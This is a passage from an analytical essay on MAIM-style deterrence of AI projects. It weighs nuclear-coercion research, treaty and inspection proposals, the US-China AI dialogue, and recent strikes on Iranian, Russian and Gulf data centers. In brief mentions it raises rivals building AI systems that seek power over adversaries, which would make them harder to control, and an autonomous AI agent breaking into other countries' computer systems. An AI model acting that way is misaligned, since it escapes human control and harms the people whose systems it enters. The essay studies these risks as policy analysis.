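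The study also covers only demands that a state change course. A Chinese demand that the United States shut down a running project would resemble the threats in the data, but a warning not to begin an intelligence recursion would be deterrence, which the study does not test. MAIM could involve either, though it would probably have to rely on demands to stop if spies discovered a project late.

Past crises are also hard to draw conclusions from. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that researchers have to decide which cases to include, account for selection effects, and work out what would have happened otherwise. A government that was afraid enough of nuclear war might give way before anyone issued an ultimatum, and would then never appear in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Their study is good evidence that nuclear weapons do little to help explicit demands succeed, but weaker evidence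 about whether fear keeps disputes from starting.

In the working paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) suggest that such fear does affect behavior. Using a new dataset of nuclear capabilities, they found that conventional conflict was substantially more likely when the nuclear balance was more stable, so leaders appear to fight less when nuclear risk is higher. This is what the stability-instability paradox predicts, and it resembles the worked example when q falls below the level needed to deter.

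Both findings could be true. Nuclear danger may discourage governments from using force while doing little to make them accept demands. That would be bad for MAIM, because the danger would hold back the threatening state, which has to order an attack, more than the racing state, which only has to keep working.

### Producing the right amount of risk

A state willing to use the risk of war would still have to create the right amount of it. Schelling imagined an ideal device for this, a box containing a roulette wheel that would start a war with a known probability each day until the other side complied. But he acknowledged that real risks are irregular and hard to judge.

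Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory also leaves out the people who make the decisions. Leaders do not control every accident in a crisis, but they still choose how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, but this did not automatically start a war. The danger comes partly from accidents, partly from how well leaders control their reactions to humiliation or provocation, and partly from what they do when others act without orders. In all these situations, leaders may misjudge their opponents and themselves.

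This criticism supports one part of Schelling's case. An opponent can't be sure that an angry or frightened leader will remain rational, so a nuclear threat can be believable even though carrying it out would be irrational. The criticism also answers Powell's claim that secure arsenals leave little to chance. But if q depends on the temper of a few people in a crisis, a government cannot set it in advance, and two governments are unlikely to estimate it the same way.

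Disagreement about q is dangerous in the model's middle range. If d is again 0.5, a threatening state that estimates the risk of war at 20 percent will attack a project that continues, and a racing state that thinks the risk is only 10 percent will continue. Both act sensibly on their own estimates, and the result is an attack that neither wanted. The reverse disagreement is much safer because a racing state that estimates the risk at 20 percent will stop. Kreps expects the period before AGI arrives to be the most dangerous because governments will be unsure about each other's abilities and intentions. That uncertainty would make these errors more likely.

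A vague danger of war might deter a cautious racing state even if nobody could say whether the risk was 2 percent or 20 percent. But the range of acceptable risks narrows as sabotage becomes less effective, and disappears when d reaches 0.37. Errors in estimating the risk therefore matter most when the threat depends most on fear of war.

The threatening state is also in the weaker position in a contest of nerves. Schelling compared a driver who parks across a road with one who finds the car there and threatens to ram it. The first driver can wait, while the second has to decide whether to collide. An AI project already under way is like the parked car. Its rival can shift the decision back to the racing state only by starting something dangerous that the racing state alone can end, and a government that values control has good reason not to do that.

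## The case for replacing sabotage threats with restraint or a treaty

Some of MAIM's critics would drop its sabotage threats rather than repair them. They propose that governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, make themselves hard to dominate, or sign a treaty limiting what anyone may build. Under each plan, governments would still have to decide how to respond to one that breaks its promise or stays outside the treaty. If that government has nuclear weapons, the response may again depend on the threat of general war.

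### Making a rival's lead survivable

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He and other RAND authors argued that halting an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

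He calls his plan Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would make the commitment official doctrine and avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone. It would learn as much as it could about foreign projects and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI hardware and by preparing society to keep working through cyberattacks and other AI-related disasters.

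The plan assumes that no single moment will let one state dominate the others. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps," unevenly across fields, with many of its benefits taking years to arrive. He thinks neither government currently behaves as if a decisive moment were close, and reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, and that a single profound threshold could change their minds.

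Mazarr's plan removes the escalation ladder that a worried state would climb to stop its rival. It relies instead on guaranteed retaliation, which he considers the true source of the Cold War's nuclear peace. The United States would be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools" against an attack on its AI projects. He does not say whether these include nuclear weapons. If they do, the threat at the top of the ladder would come from the state that owns a project instead of the state that wants to stop it, much as in the advance commitment that Wildeford and Delaney suggested. The promise of restraint would make the United States less likely to need such retaliation, but carrying it out would be just as dangerous.

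Some of the plan's elements work against each other. If both countries hid and dispersed their hardware, each would know less about the other's progress. Heavy investment to avoid falling behind would look much like racing to observers abroad. And if a government stopped believing in gradual progress, hardening would already have closed off the milder ways to stop its rival.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the United States more resilient. They trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy would strengthen the American AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can still respond afterward,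 so its government does not need to fire in haste.

The strategy can work only if a country that comes second can build countermeasures in time. If leaders believed that it could, they would have less reason to race or to sabotage a rival, which in the earlier worked example means lowering both G and L. This comes closer than any other alternative to removing the last rung from disputes over AI, because it doesn't rely on threats to stop a project. Nuclear weapons would still matter, since a country can most easily survive a rival's lead if the rival cannot disable its arsenal. Fearon thinks that AGI would not enable a rival to do so. If he is wrong, the countermeasures would have to work the first time, against weapons that nobody has yet seen.

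### Whether restraint would hold

A promise not to attack is reliable only if each side has good reasons to keep it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This version is played only once, so neither side can punish a cheat later. Subsequent versions add repeated play. In a separate RAND model, states weigh the perceived advantage of moving first against dangers such as war and loss of control. Its results suggest that their incentives will continue to favor acceleration.

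In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of a race have the payoffs wrong. The table shows one state's payoffs under their reconstruction of the supporters' view and under their own revision. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| View and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing: hold back | 3 | 0 |
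| Supporters of racing: race | 4 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: race | 3 | 1 |

With the supporters' payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, so they lower the payoff when both sides race. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, so racing alone becomes no better than mutual restraint. Restraint is still fragile even with these changes, because holding back never has a higher payoff than racing, and has a lower one if the rival races.

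A penalty for racing alone would make restraint more stable. On the supporters' numbers, the penalty would have to be greater than 1 before a state would rather hold back with its rival than race alone, while on the revised numbers any penalty would be enough. A milder threat can enforce an agreement when a lead is worth less, so measures that make a rival's lead survivable would also make a treaty easier to enforce.

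Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline penalty. They admit that few people have proposed concrete enforcement methods, and that these methods would need to be very strong and perhaps apply to rather small violations.

### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would keep the threats but draw the red lines earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both activities take longer than an intelligence recursion might, and are harder to hide. The threatening state would therefore have time to try mild measures first, starting by refusing to sell chips or chipmaking equipment.

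MAIM's supporters want to stop the most dangerous projects and let other AI work continue. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, to prevent advanced AI development altogether. He accepts that this would delay some of the technology's benefits. States would also lose more by complying, since a state that had to give up large data centers would lose much of its AI industry. He suggests combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI, which would reduce what states lose by stopping.

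He made the proposal in April 2025, and the data centers have kept growing. A red line today would have to permit sites like Project Rainier in Indiana, or require their owners to shut them down.

Earlier red lines would give a state years to persuade or obstruct its rival, so it would be less likely to reach the last rung, but that rung would remain. If a nuclear power made its own chips and ignored every milder measure, its rivals would again have to choose between accepting the violation and attacking its territory.

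### A moratorium backed by airstrikes

In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," a line Abecassis quotes. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs. He expected superintelligence built under the conditions at the time to kill everyone on Earth.

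Yudkowsky therefore says openly that enforcement could reach the last rung of the escalation ladder. Under his proposal, unlike MAIM, the governments making the threat would have given up their own large training runs, so a holdout could not accuse them of wanting superintelligence for themselves. That might make an attack easier to justify, but whether a government would risk nuclear war depends on whether its leaders share his forecast. If leaders everywhere shared it, nobody would build the data center. Governments would need the threat most against leaders who thought the forecast was wrong, and those leaders would see an airstrike as an unprovoked attack on their country.

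In November 2025 the institute published a draft agreement that Abecassis co-wrote. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used for training, track advanced chips and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. The permitted responses to a violation range from trade restrictions and sanctions to cyber operations and military strikes on AI infrastructure.

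These steps resemble MAIM's ladder, but they have a legal basis and include some milder rungs. They would be most credible against a small country without nuclear weapons, because the United States and China would be on the same side. They would be least credible if one of those two broke the agreement. The other would then face the same choice as under MAIM, and nuclear retaliation would be just as destructive.

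Hendrycks and colleagues reject a purely voluntary moratorium because they think states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. Past arms control between the superpowers suggests a milder penalty for cheating, which is that the other side stops complying too. If one superpower had started building a nationwide missile defense in the 1970s, the other could have left the ABM Treaty and built more missiles. An AI treaty could work the same way if a state that resumed its project could catch up before the cheater gained a decisive lead. Such a treaty would not need the last rung, but Yudkowsky thinks that condition isn't met, since he expects the first superintelligence to be fatal whoever builds it.

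### Inspections and off-switches

Any limit on AI, whether a rival or a treaty imposes it, requires someone to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually do these inspections. An AI inspector could examine code and commands at a site and report only whether the site complied, without revealing commercial or military secrets. A report of compliance would remove a reason to attack, while evidence of a violation would help a rival limit its attack to the offending project.

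A joint off-switch would go further, because it would let rivals halt a project without hacking or bombing it. Using it should also cause less anger than a surprise attack, since the owner would have agreed to the procedure in advance. But a state that thought it was about to win might disconnect the switch or move the work to an undeclared site, and its rivals would then have to fall back on the MAIM ladder. The switch would therefore add a safer early step to the ladder without removing the last one.

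Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, doubts that governments will be able to see enough of their rivals' AI progress. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on observing computing power, chips and data centers, when better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much and be far less visible. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that cost much less than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

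Arnold adds that many companies work at many sites, that a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it, and that AI inspectors do not yet exist. A government that expected sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information suggesting that its AI was behind. He worries about a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and so decides to attack first. His objection about monitoring applies to treaties too, since a government cannot respond to a violation it cannot see. But under a treaty, a missed warning or a false alarm need not lead straight to sabotage.

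Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains why rivals may refuse better inspections even when they are technically possible. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

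Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check a run's size, inspectors might need records of chip use and network traffic. Those records could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes the general trade-off, in which information that reassures one state can also give it a military advantage.

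According to Daley, fear of spying reinforces itself. A government that fears spying shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and these demands increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it lets both inspectors and spies learn more from the same data.

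Daley's remedy is to let the inspected state verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. AI inspectors that reported only compliance or violation would fit that aim. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says this does not show that the methods would work against a hostile government. He also wants experts from both countries to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists took two decades to develop methods for verifying a complete nuclear test ban, which he thinks is far too slow for AI.

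The history of arms control gives some support for starting with limited measures. AMC Insights (2026) finds that oversight often increases with a weapon's risk, but concludes that AI rules are most feasible when they rely on measures such as monitoring requirements rather than intrusive inspections. Daley's declarations would be a measure of this kind. A government could learn from them about a very large training run, but would learn little about an intelligence recursion on computers that a company already had.

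Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control does not suit AGI. They propose new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Daley's example penalties, closer inspection and suspended market access, do not require an attack. But he assumes that both governments want early warning and that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader who expected one would have no reason to accept monitoring. Daley's scheme can do without the threat of general war because it covers the case in which states least want to escalate. Even then, he warns, if inspectors discover a forbidden run after its owners have trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

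### Deterrence as a temporary measure

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that governments will need some form of cooperation even if MAIM works at first, because AI development will gradually depend less on the large data centers that MAIM threatens.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM works only if leaders believe their rivals consider advanced AI dangerous enough to attack, so key officials must already believe in MAIM. Nuclear deterrence had a similar weakness, because some officer or official might not have understood it, but nuclear weapons changed less than AI does. The two researchers think eventual escalation is quite plausible if rivals do not reduce their threats to each other over time.

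They do not conclude that states should reject deterrence, because they cannot tell whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. One danger of deterrence is that rivals might design AI systems to seek power over an adversary, which could make the systems harder to control. But states might do this even without deterrence, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to the risk.

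Hendrycks and Khoja also treat MAIM as temporary, so the two sides disagree less about the long-term goal than about how safe it is to rely on threats in the meantime. If talks stall while the threat to a few large sites weakens, the threatening state will again have to give up or threaten something worse.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but not about limits on it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue,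 while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term.

Before traveling to China in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims were for the two countries to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

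The incident channel could still be useful on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. A warning could keep the victim from mistaking such an accident for an overt cyberattack, but a government that had carried out real sabotage could also use the channel to call it an accident. Triolo said both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

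Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what current relations allow. Neither announcement mentions inspections, limits on training or a promise not to attack AI projects. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which leaves little room for a treaty while he is in office.

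## Do attacks on strategic sites stay limited?

MAIM's supporters think a state could sabotage or even bomb a rival's AI project without starting a wider conflict, while many critics expect the conflict to grow. Governments have attacked strategic sites, or come close to it, often enough since the 1960s to provide some evidence.

Small Wars Journal's *Coercive Signaling, Cognitive Warfare, or Total War?* (2026), an analysis of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, distinguishes vertical escalation, in which attacks become more intense or direct, from horizontal escalation, in which they spread to new places, participants or kinds of target. Escalation on the MAIM ladder is mostly vertical, but the last rung includes horizontal escalation to assets unrelated to AI. Two states could therefore end up in a wider conflict even if neither uses heavier weapons.

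The table gives the closest MAIM rung for each case, although most of these governments did not think in terms of a ladder. It counts Israel as nuclear-armed, though Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons.

| Attacker and date | Target | Nuclear weapons | Highest rung reached | Reply | Effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1963–64 (considered) | China's nuclear program | US yes, China not yet | None | None; China tested a bomb | None |
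| Soviet Union, 1969 (threatened) | China's nuclear sites | Both | Border battles, no attack on the sites | Chinese military alert, then talks | Evacuations in China |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Israel yes, Iraq no | Kinetic attack | No military reply | One French engineer killed |
| Israel and United States, from about 2007 | Iran's nuclear program | Attackers yes, Iran no | Covert sabotage | Cyberattacks, more enrichment | Several scientists killed |
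| Israel and United States, June 2025 | Iran's nuclear sites, then other targets | Attackers yes, Iran no | Broader hostilities | Missiles at Israel and at a US base in Qatar | At least 436 civilians killed in Iran, about 30 people in Israel |
| Israel and United States, from February 2026 | Iran | Attackers yes, Iran no | Broader hostilities | Attacks on Gulf states, ships and data centers | Harm in several countries; oil shipping disrupted |
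| India, May 2025 | Alleged militant sites, then air bases, in Pakistan | Both | Kinetic attack | Attacks on Indian bases | About 40 civilians killed in Pakistan, about 20 in India |
| Ukraine, June 2025 | Russian bomber bases | Russia yes, Ukraine no | Kinetic attack in an existing war | Large conventional air attack | At least four people killed by the reply |
| Iran, March 2026 | Amazon data centers in the Gulf | US yes, Iran and hosts no | Kinetic attack in an existing war | No distinct reply | Regional outages, some data lost |
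| Russia and Ukraine, September–October 2026 | Each other's data centers | Russia yes, Ukraine no | Kinetic attack in an existing war | Attacks in kind | About 100,000 Ukrainian households offline; outages across Russia |

### Two attacks on China that never happened

The Kennedy administration feared a nuclear-armed China enough to sound out the Soviet Union about preventing one. While the American diplomat Averell Harriman was in Moscow in July 1963 to negotiate the test ban, he had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

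In a 1964 State Department study, Robert Johnson examined options for attacking China's nuclear sites, from covert sabotage to open air attack, and advised against them. He argued that an attack would probably only delay China's program, that American intelligence might not know about every site, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risk. That September President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on October 16.

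MAIM's critics make the first two of these arguments today. The third probably mattered more, because it meant the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence could not draw the same conclusion, so American restraint in 1964 is weak evidence of how governments would act on AI.

The second case came closer to war. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border, and dozens died. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. By then China had a few nuclear weapons but little ability to deliver them to Soviet cities. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing's airport, and border talks opened in October.

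The Soviet threat seems to have helped bring China to the table, and the fighting stayed on the frontier. But China kept the nuclear program that Moscow had threatened, and tested two more weapons in late September, after the airport meeting. Its leaders also feared for much more than their nuclear sites. In October they left Beijing and put the armed forces on alert because they suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. The crisis fits deterrence by denial less well than it fits Schelling's view that a limited threat draws much of its strength from the wider war that might follow.

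### Iraq and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria and stayed publicly silent about it for more than a decade. Syria denied building a reactor and did not retaliate either. Israel's silence probably helped by sparing the Syrian government a public humiliation that it would have had to answer. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state can stop a dangerous project with one limited attack.

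In both cases the victim was much weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. The raid on Osirak did not end Iraq's interest in the bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a larger, secret enrichment program, though historians disagree about how far the raid caused this.

Hendrycks and Khoja chose Iran for their analogy in September 2025. It fits well because the campaign against Iran escalated in much the same way as the MAIM ladder. It began with espionage and covert sabotage, including Stuxnet, explosions at the Natanz enrichment plant and killings of scientists. Iran replied at a similar level. American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks carried out between 2011 and 2013 on US banks and other companies. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level until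 then and a short technical step from weapons grade.

These years are the best evidence that the lower rungs can stay limited. Israel and the United States traded sabotage with Iran for more than a decade without open war over it. But the sabotage did not stop Iran's nuclear program, and on June 13, 2025, Israel moved up to air attacks. It hit nuclear sites, but it also killed commanders and bombed missile forces, state television and a prison. The United States joined on June 22, striking only three nuclear sites. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel. It was much more restrained toward the United States, giving advance warning of a volley at an American base in Qatar that killed nobody. A ceasefire began on June 24.

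The rights group HRANA counted 1,190 dead in Iran and identified 436 of them as civilians, and Iranian attacks killed about 30 people in Israel. The war lasted only 12 days. The exchange between Washington and Tehran was even shorter and was limited to military and nuclear targets. When Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September of that year, a reader could reasonably have concluded that an attack on a dangerous program could stop near the fourth rung.

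The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the attacks had set back Iran's program by one to two years. Eight months after the attacks, in February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, launching about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). Iran responded to this much larger attack by widening the conflict. It struck commercial data centers in neighboring countries in March and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

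A round of fighting in June shows how an exchange of strikes can stay moderate in force and still spread to other countries. The United States hit what it called surveillance, communications and air-defense systems, and Iranian authorities alleged that the strikes had also damaged drinking-water reservoirs. Iran answered with missiles and drones against American military targets in Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, Iran may have calibrated this reply to limit how much the fighting intensified. The reply still put people in those three countries at risk. The article calls the method triangular coercion, in which a weaker state presses a stronger one through third parties that have influence over it.

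Pauses did not last long. In late June the United States and Iran agreed to stop tit-for-tat attacks and resume talks (Iran Herald, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*). D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*, noted that they had done so "once again," after American strikes on Iran's coast in response to an attack on a commercial ship. By July 8 the truce had broken down, according to Turse (2026), in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*.

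At the start of December the war was nine months old. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Donald Trump no longer wanted an agreement and was relying on a naval blockade of Iran's ports. The speaker of Iran's parliament replied that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would. In November the British navy's monitoring center recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in the region, and by December 4 the American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, according to CBS News. Trump said that day that new Israeli strikes would "make sense." The fighting had also reached Lebanon, where a UN human rights report found grounds to believe that Israel and the armed group Hezbollah had committed war crimes.

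The United States and Israel had many quarrels with Iran, so its nuclear program cannot explain the whole conflict. Still, the case now counts against the analogy, because sabotage led to air attacks, which led to a long war across the region. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that Iran lacked the weapons to make Washington stop, whereas two nuclear powers would both be more careful. That may be true, but their caution would then come from fear of nuclear war, not from anything about the sabotage itself.

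If an attack delays a program by a year or two and the owner starts again, the attacker has to keep attacking, and each attack is another chance for the conflict to grow. Supporters of MAIM hope that states would use the delay to negotiate. The United States and Iran had eight months and did not reach a settlement.

### Attacks on the soil of nuclear powers

In 2025 several states bombed nuclear-armed countries, and none of those countries responded with nuclear weapons. This is better evidence for MAIM than the attacks on Iraq and Iran, because the countries bombed in 2025 could have responded that way.

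On May 7, 2025, India struck nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it described as militant bases, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-held Kashmir. India called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. That limit held for about three days. By May 10 each country was hitting the other's air bases, and one of India's targets was near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defense minister then denied that one had been scheduled. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire that day, after American officials pressed both. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths, and India about 20.

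India and Pakistan both had reason to think the other would not use nuclear weapons over strikes of this kind, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. They also stopped sooner than they had in some earlier conflicts, perhaps because they could see how fast they were escalating. Rivals in a contest over AI would have less common ground. India and Pakistan have decades of experience with each other's crises and a rough shared sense of which targets are tolerable, while the United States and China have never exchanged air attacks on each other's territory.

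On June 1, 2025, Ukrainian drones hit long-range aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, at several bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised seven months earlier, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. On June 6, Russia launched a large conventional missile and drone attack that killed at least four people, and said it was responding to terrorist acts.

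If damaging a nuclear power's bombers did not provoke a nuclear response, a threat to use nuclear weapons over a bombed data center is harder to believe. That weakens Wildeford and Delaney's case against MAIM. But Russia was in the fourth year of its invasion and was already attacking Ukraine with almost everything short of nuclear weapons. It did not have to decide whether to start a war, and its enemy could not threaten its survival. An American president who had just lost a major AI site to Chinese missiles would have to decide both whether to go to war and whether China threatened the country's survival.

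### Data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the *Guardian*, as cited by Dawn, this was perhaps the first campaign in which a state deliberately struck commercial data centers to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence. Iran justified its list of technology targets by calling such civilian-owned sites "functional extensions of adversarial power."

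Most of the harm in these places fell on customers. The fire-suppression systems added water damage to the physical destruction, and in September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups. The United States did not answer with a separate, matching attack, but it was already bombing Iran, so its response is weak evidence of how it would react in peacetime.

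About a month later, Iran threatened a $30 billion data center in the UAE that belongs to Stargate, a program of very large sites for OpenAI, but did not carry out the threat. Help Net Security concluded that cheap drones can reach expensive buildings. By September the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for the campus, and insurance for sites in the Gulf had become more expensive. The strikes on ordinary data centers and the threat against one meant for AI therefore seem to have made a government reconsider a major investment, which is roughly what MAIM's supporters hope a threat to machines can do.

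The UAE, however, was not racing anyone to superintelligence, and its American partners can build in Texas instead. Iran also made its threat during a war in which it had already shown that it would attack. In October its security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Nobody can separate the effect of the threat to one campus from investors' fear of the war as a whole.

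The exchange between Russia and Ukraine has come closer than any other conflict to a maiming attack against a nuclear power. In September 2026 Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers and telephone networks. It hit at least six data centers, and an attack on September 23 cut off fixed-line connections for about 100,000 households in the Kyiv region, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones disabled, wholly or in part, three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One of them, in Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model.

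Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, called one of the attacks "our tit-for-tat response." A state that answers in kind tells its enemy which limit it is observing, a method Schelling would have recognized. But the wider pattern looks less contained. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) describes how both countries extended their attacks over the year from energy sites to ports, merchant ships, online retailers' warehouses and then data centers. When Ukraine hit the warehouses of two Russian retailers, Russia hit their Ukrainian equivalents. Each reply matched the last attack, but the range of acceptable targets still grew. Within days of the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit another data center, which Russia's largest bank was building.

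The effects reached far beyond AI. Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reported that the strike in the city of Vladimir disrupted more than 80 Yandex services and damaged electrical substations. About 1,600 customers lost power, and crews had to restore heating and water. Banks, supermarkets and taxi services failed in parts of Russia, and users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia also had trouble. Yandex's cloud business had more than 64,000 corporate customers. A start-up whose dating app had 8,000 users could not reach its backup, which it kept with Yandex.

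Few people seem to have been hurt. Officials reported nine injuries in the Kaluga region during the second attack but did not tie them to the data center, and Yandex reported no casualties at Vladimir, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). Moving data centers away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would reduce injuries and damage to local power and water. It would not prevent the outages, because people hundreds of miles away depend on these buildings. Attacking a site that only trained AI models would cause far less disruption, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, some data centers do both training and other work.

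It is unclear how much the attacks damaged Russian AI. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many servers were beyond repair, and a source told a Russian newspaper that replacing equipment might take up to six months. Yandex's supercomputers use American chips that sanctions make hard to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks to set Russian AI back further but hardly affect the global race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. Russia had less at stake in these machines than the United States would have in its largest sites.

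Earlier Russian attacks had led Ukrainian companies to move servers abroad, according to a BBC report cited in Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google* (2026). Amazon stores more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian bodies. This makes Ukraine harder to hurt without attacking the countries that host its servers. If an AI developer moved its work to allied countries, a rival would also have to choose between giving up and widening the conflict to new states. Training runs are harder to move than stored data, so moving them would take longer, but a long campaign would give developers the time and motive to do it.

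### War games and a false alarm

Researchers have also used games to study situations that have no historical precedent. In one strategy game about the AI race, teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system, and the game's developers have grown more worried about this. Interfering with the chip supply in these games slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the players less stable.

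*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises with a narrower setting, in which participants, guided by a simulated national security advisor, had to respond to an AI crisis. Belief that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage led to more aggressive responses. Similarly, in RAND's game-theory model of the race, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make competition less stable.

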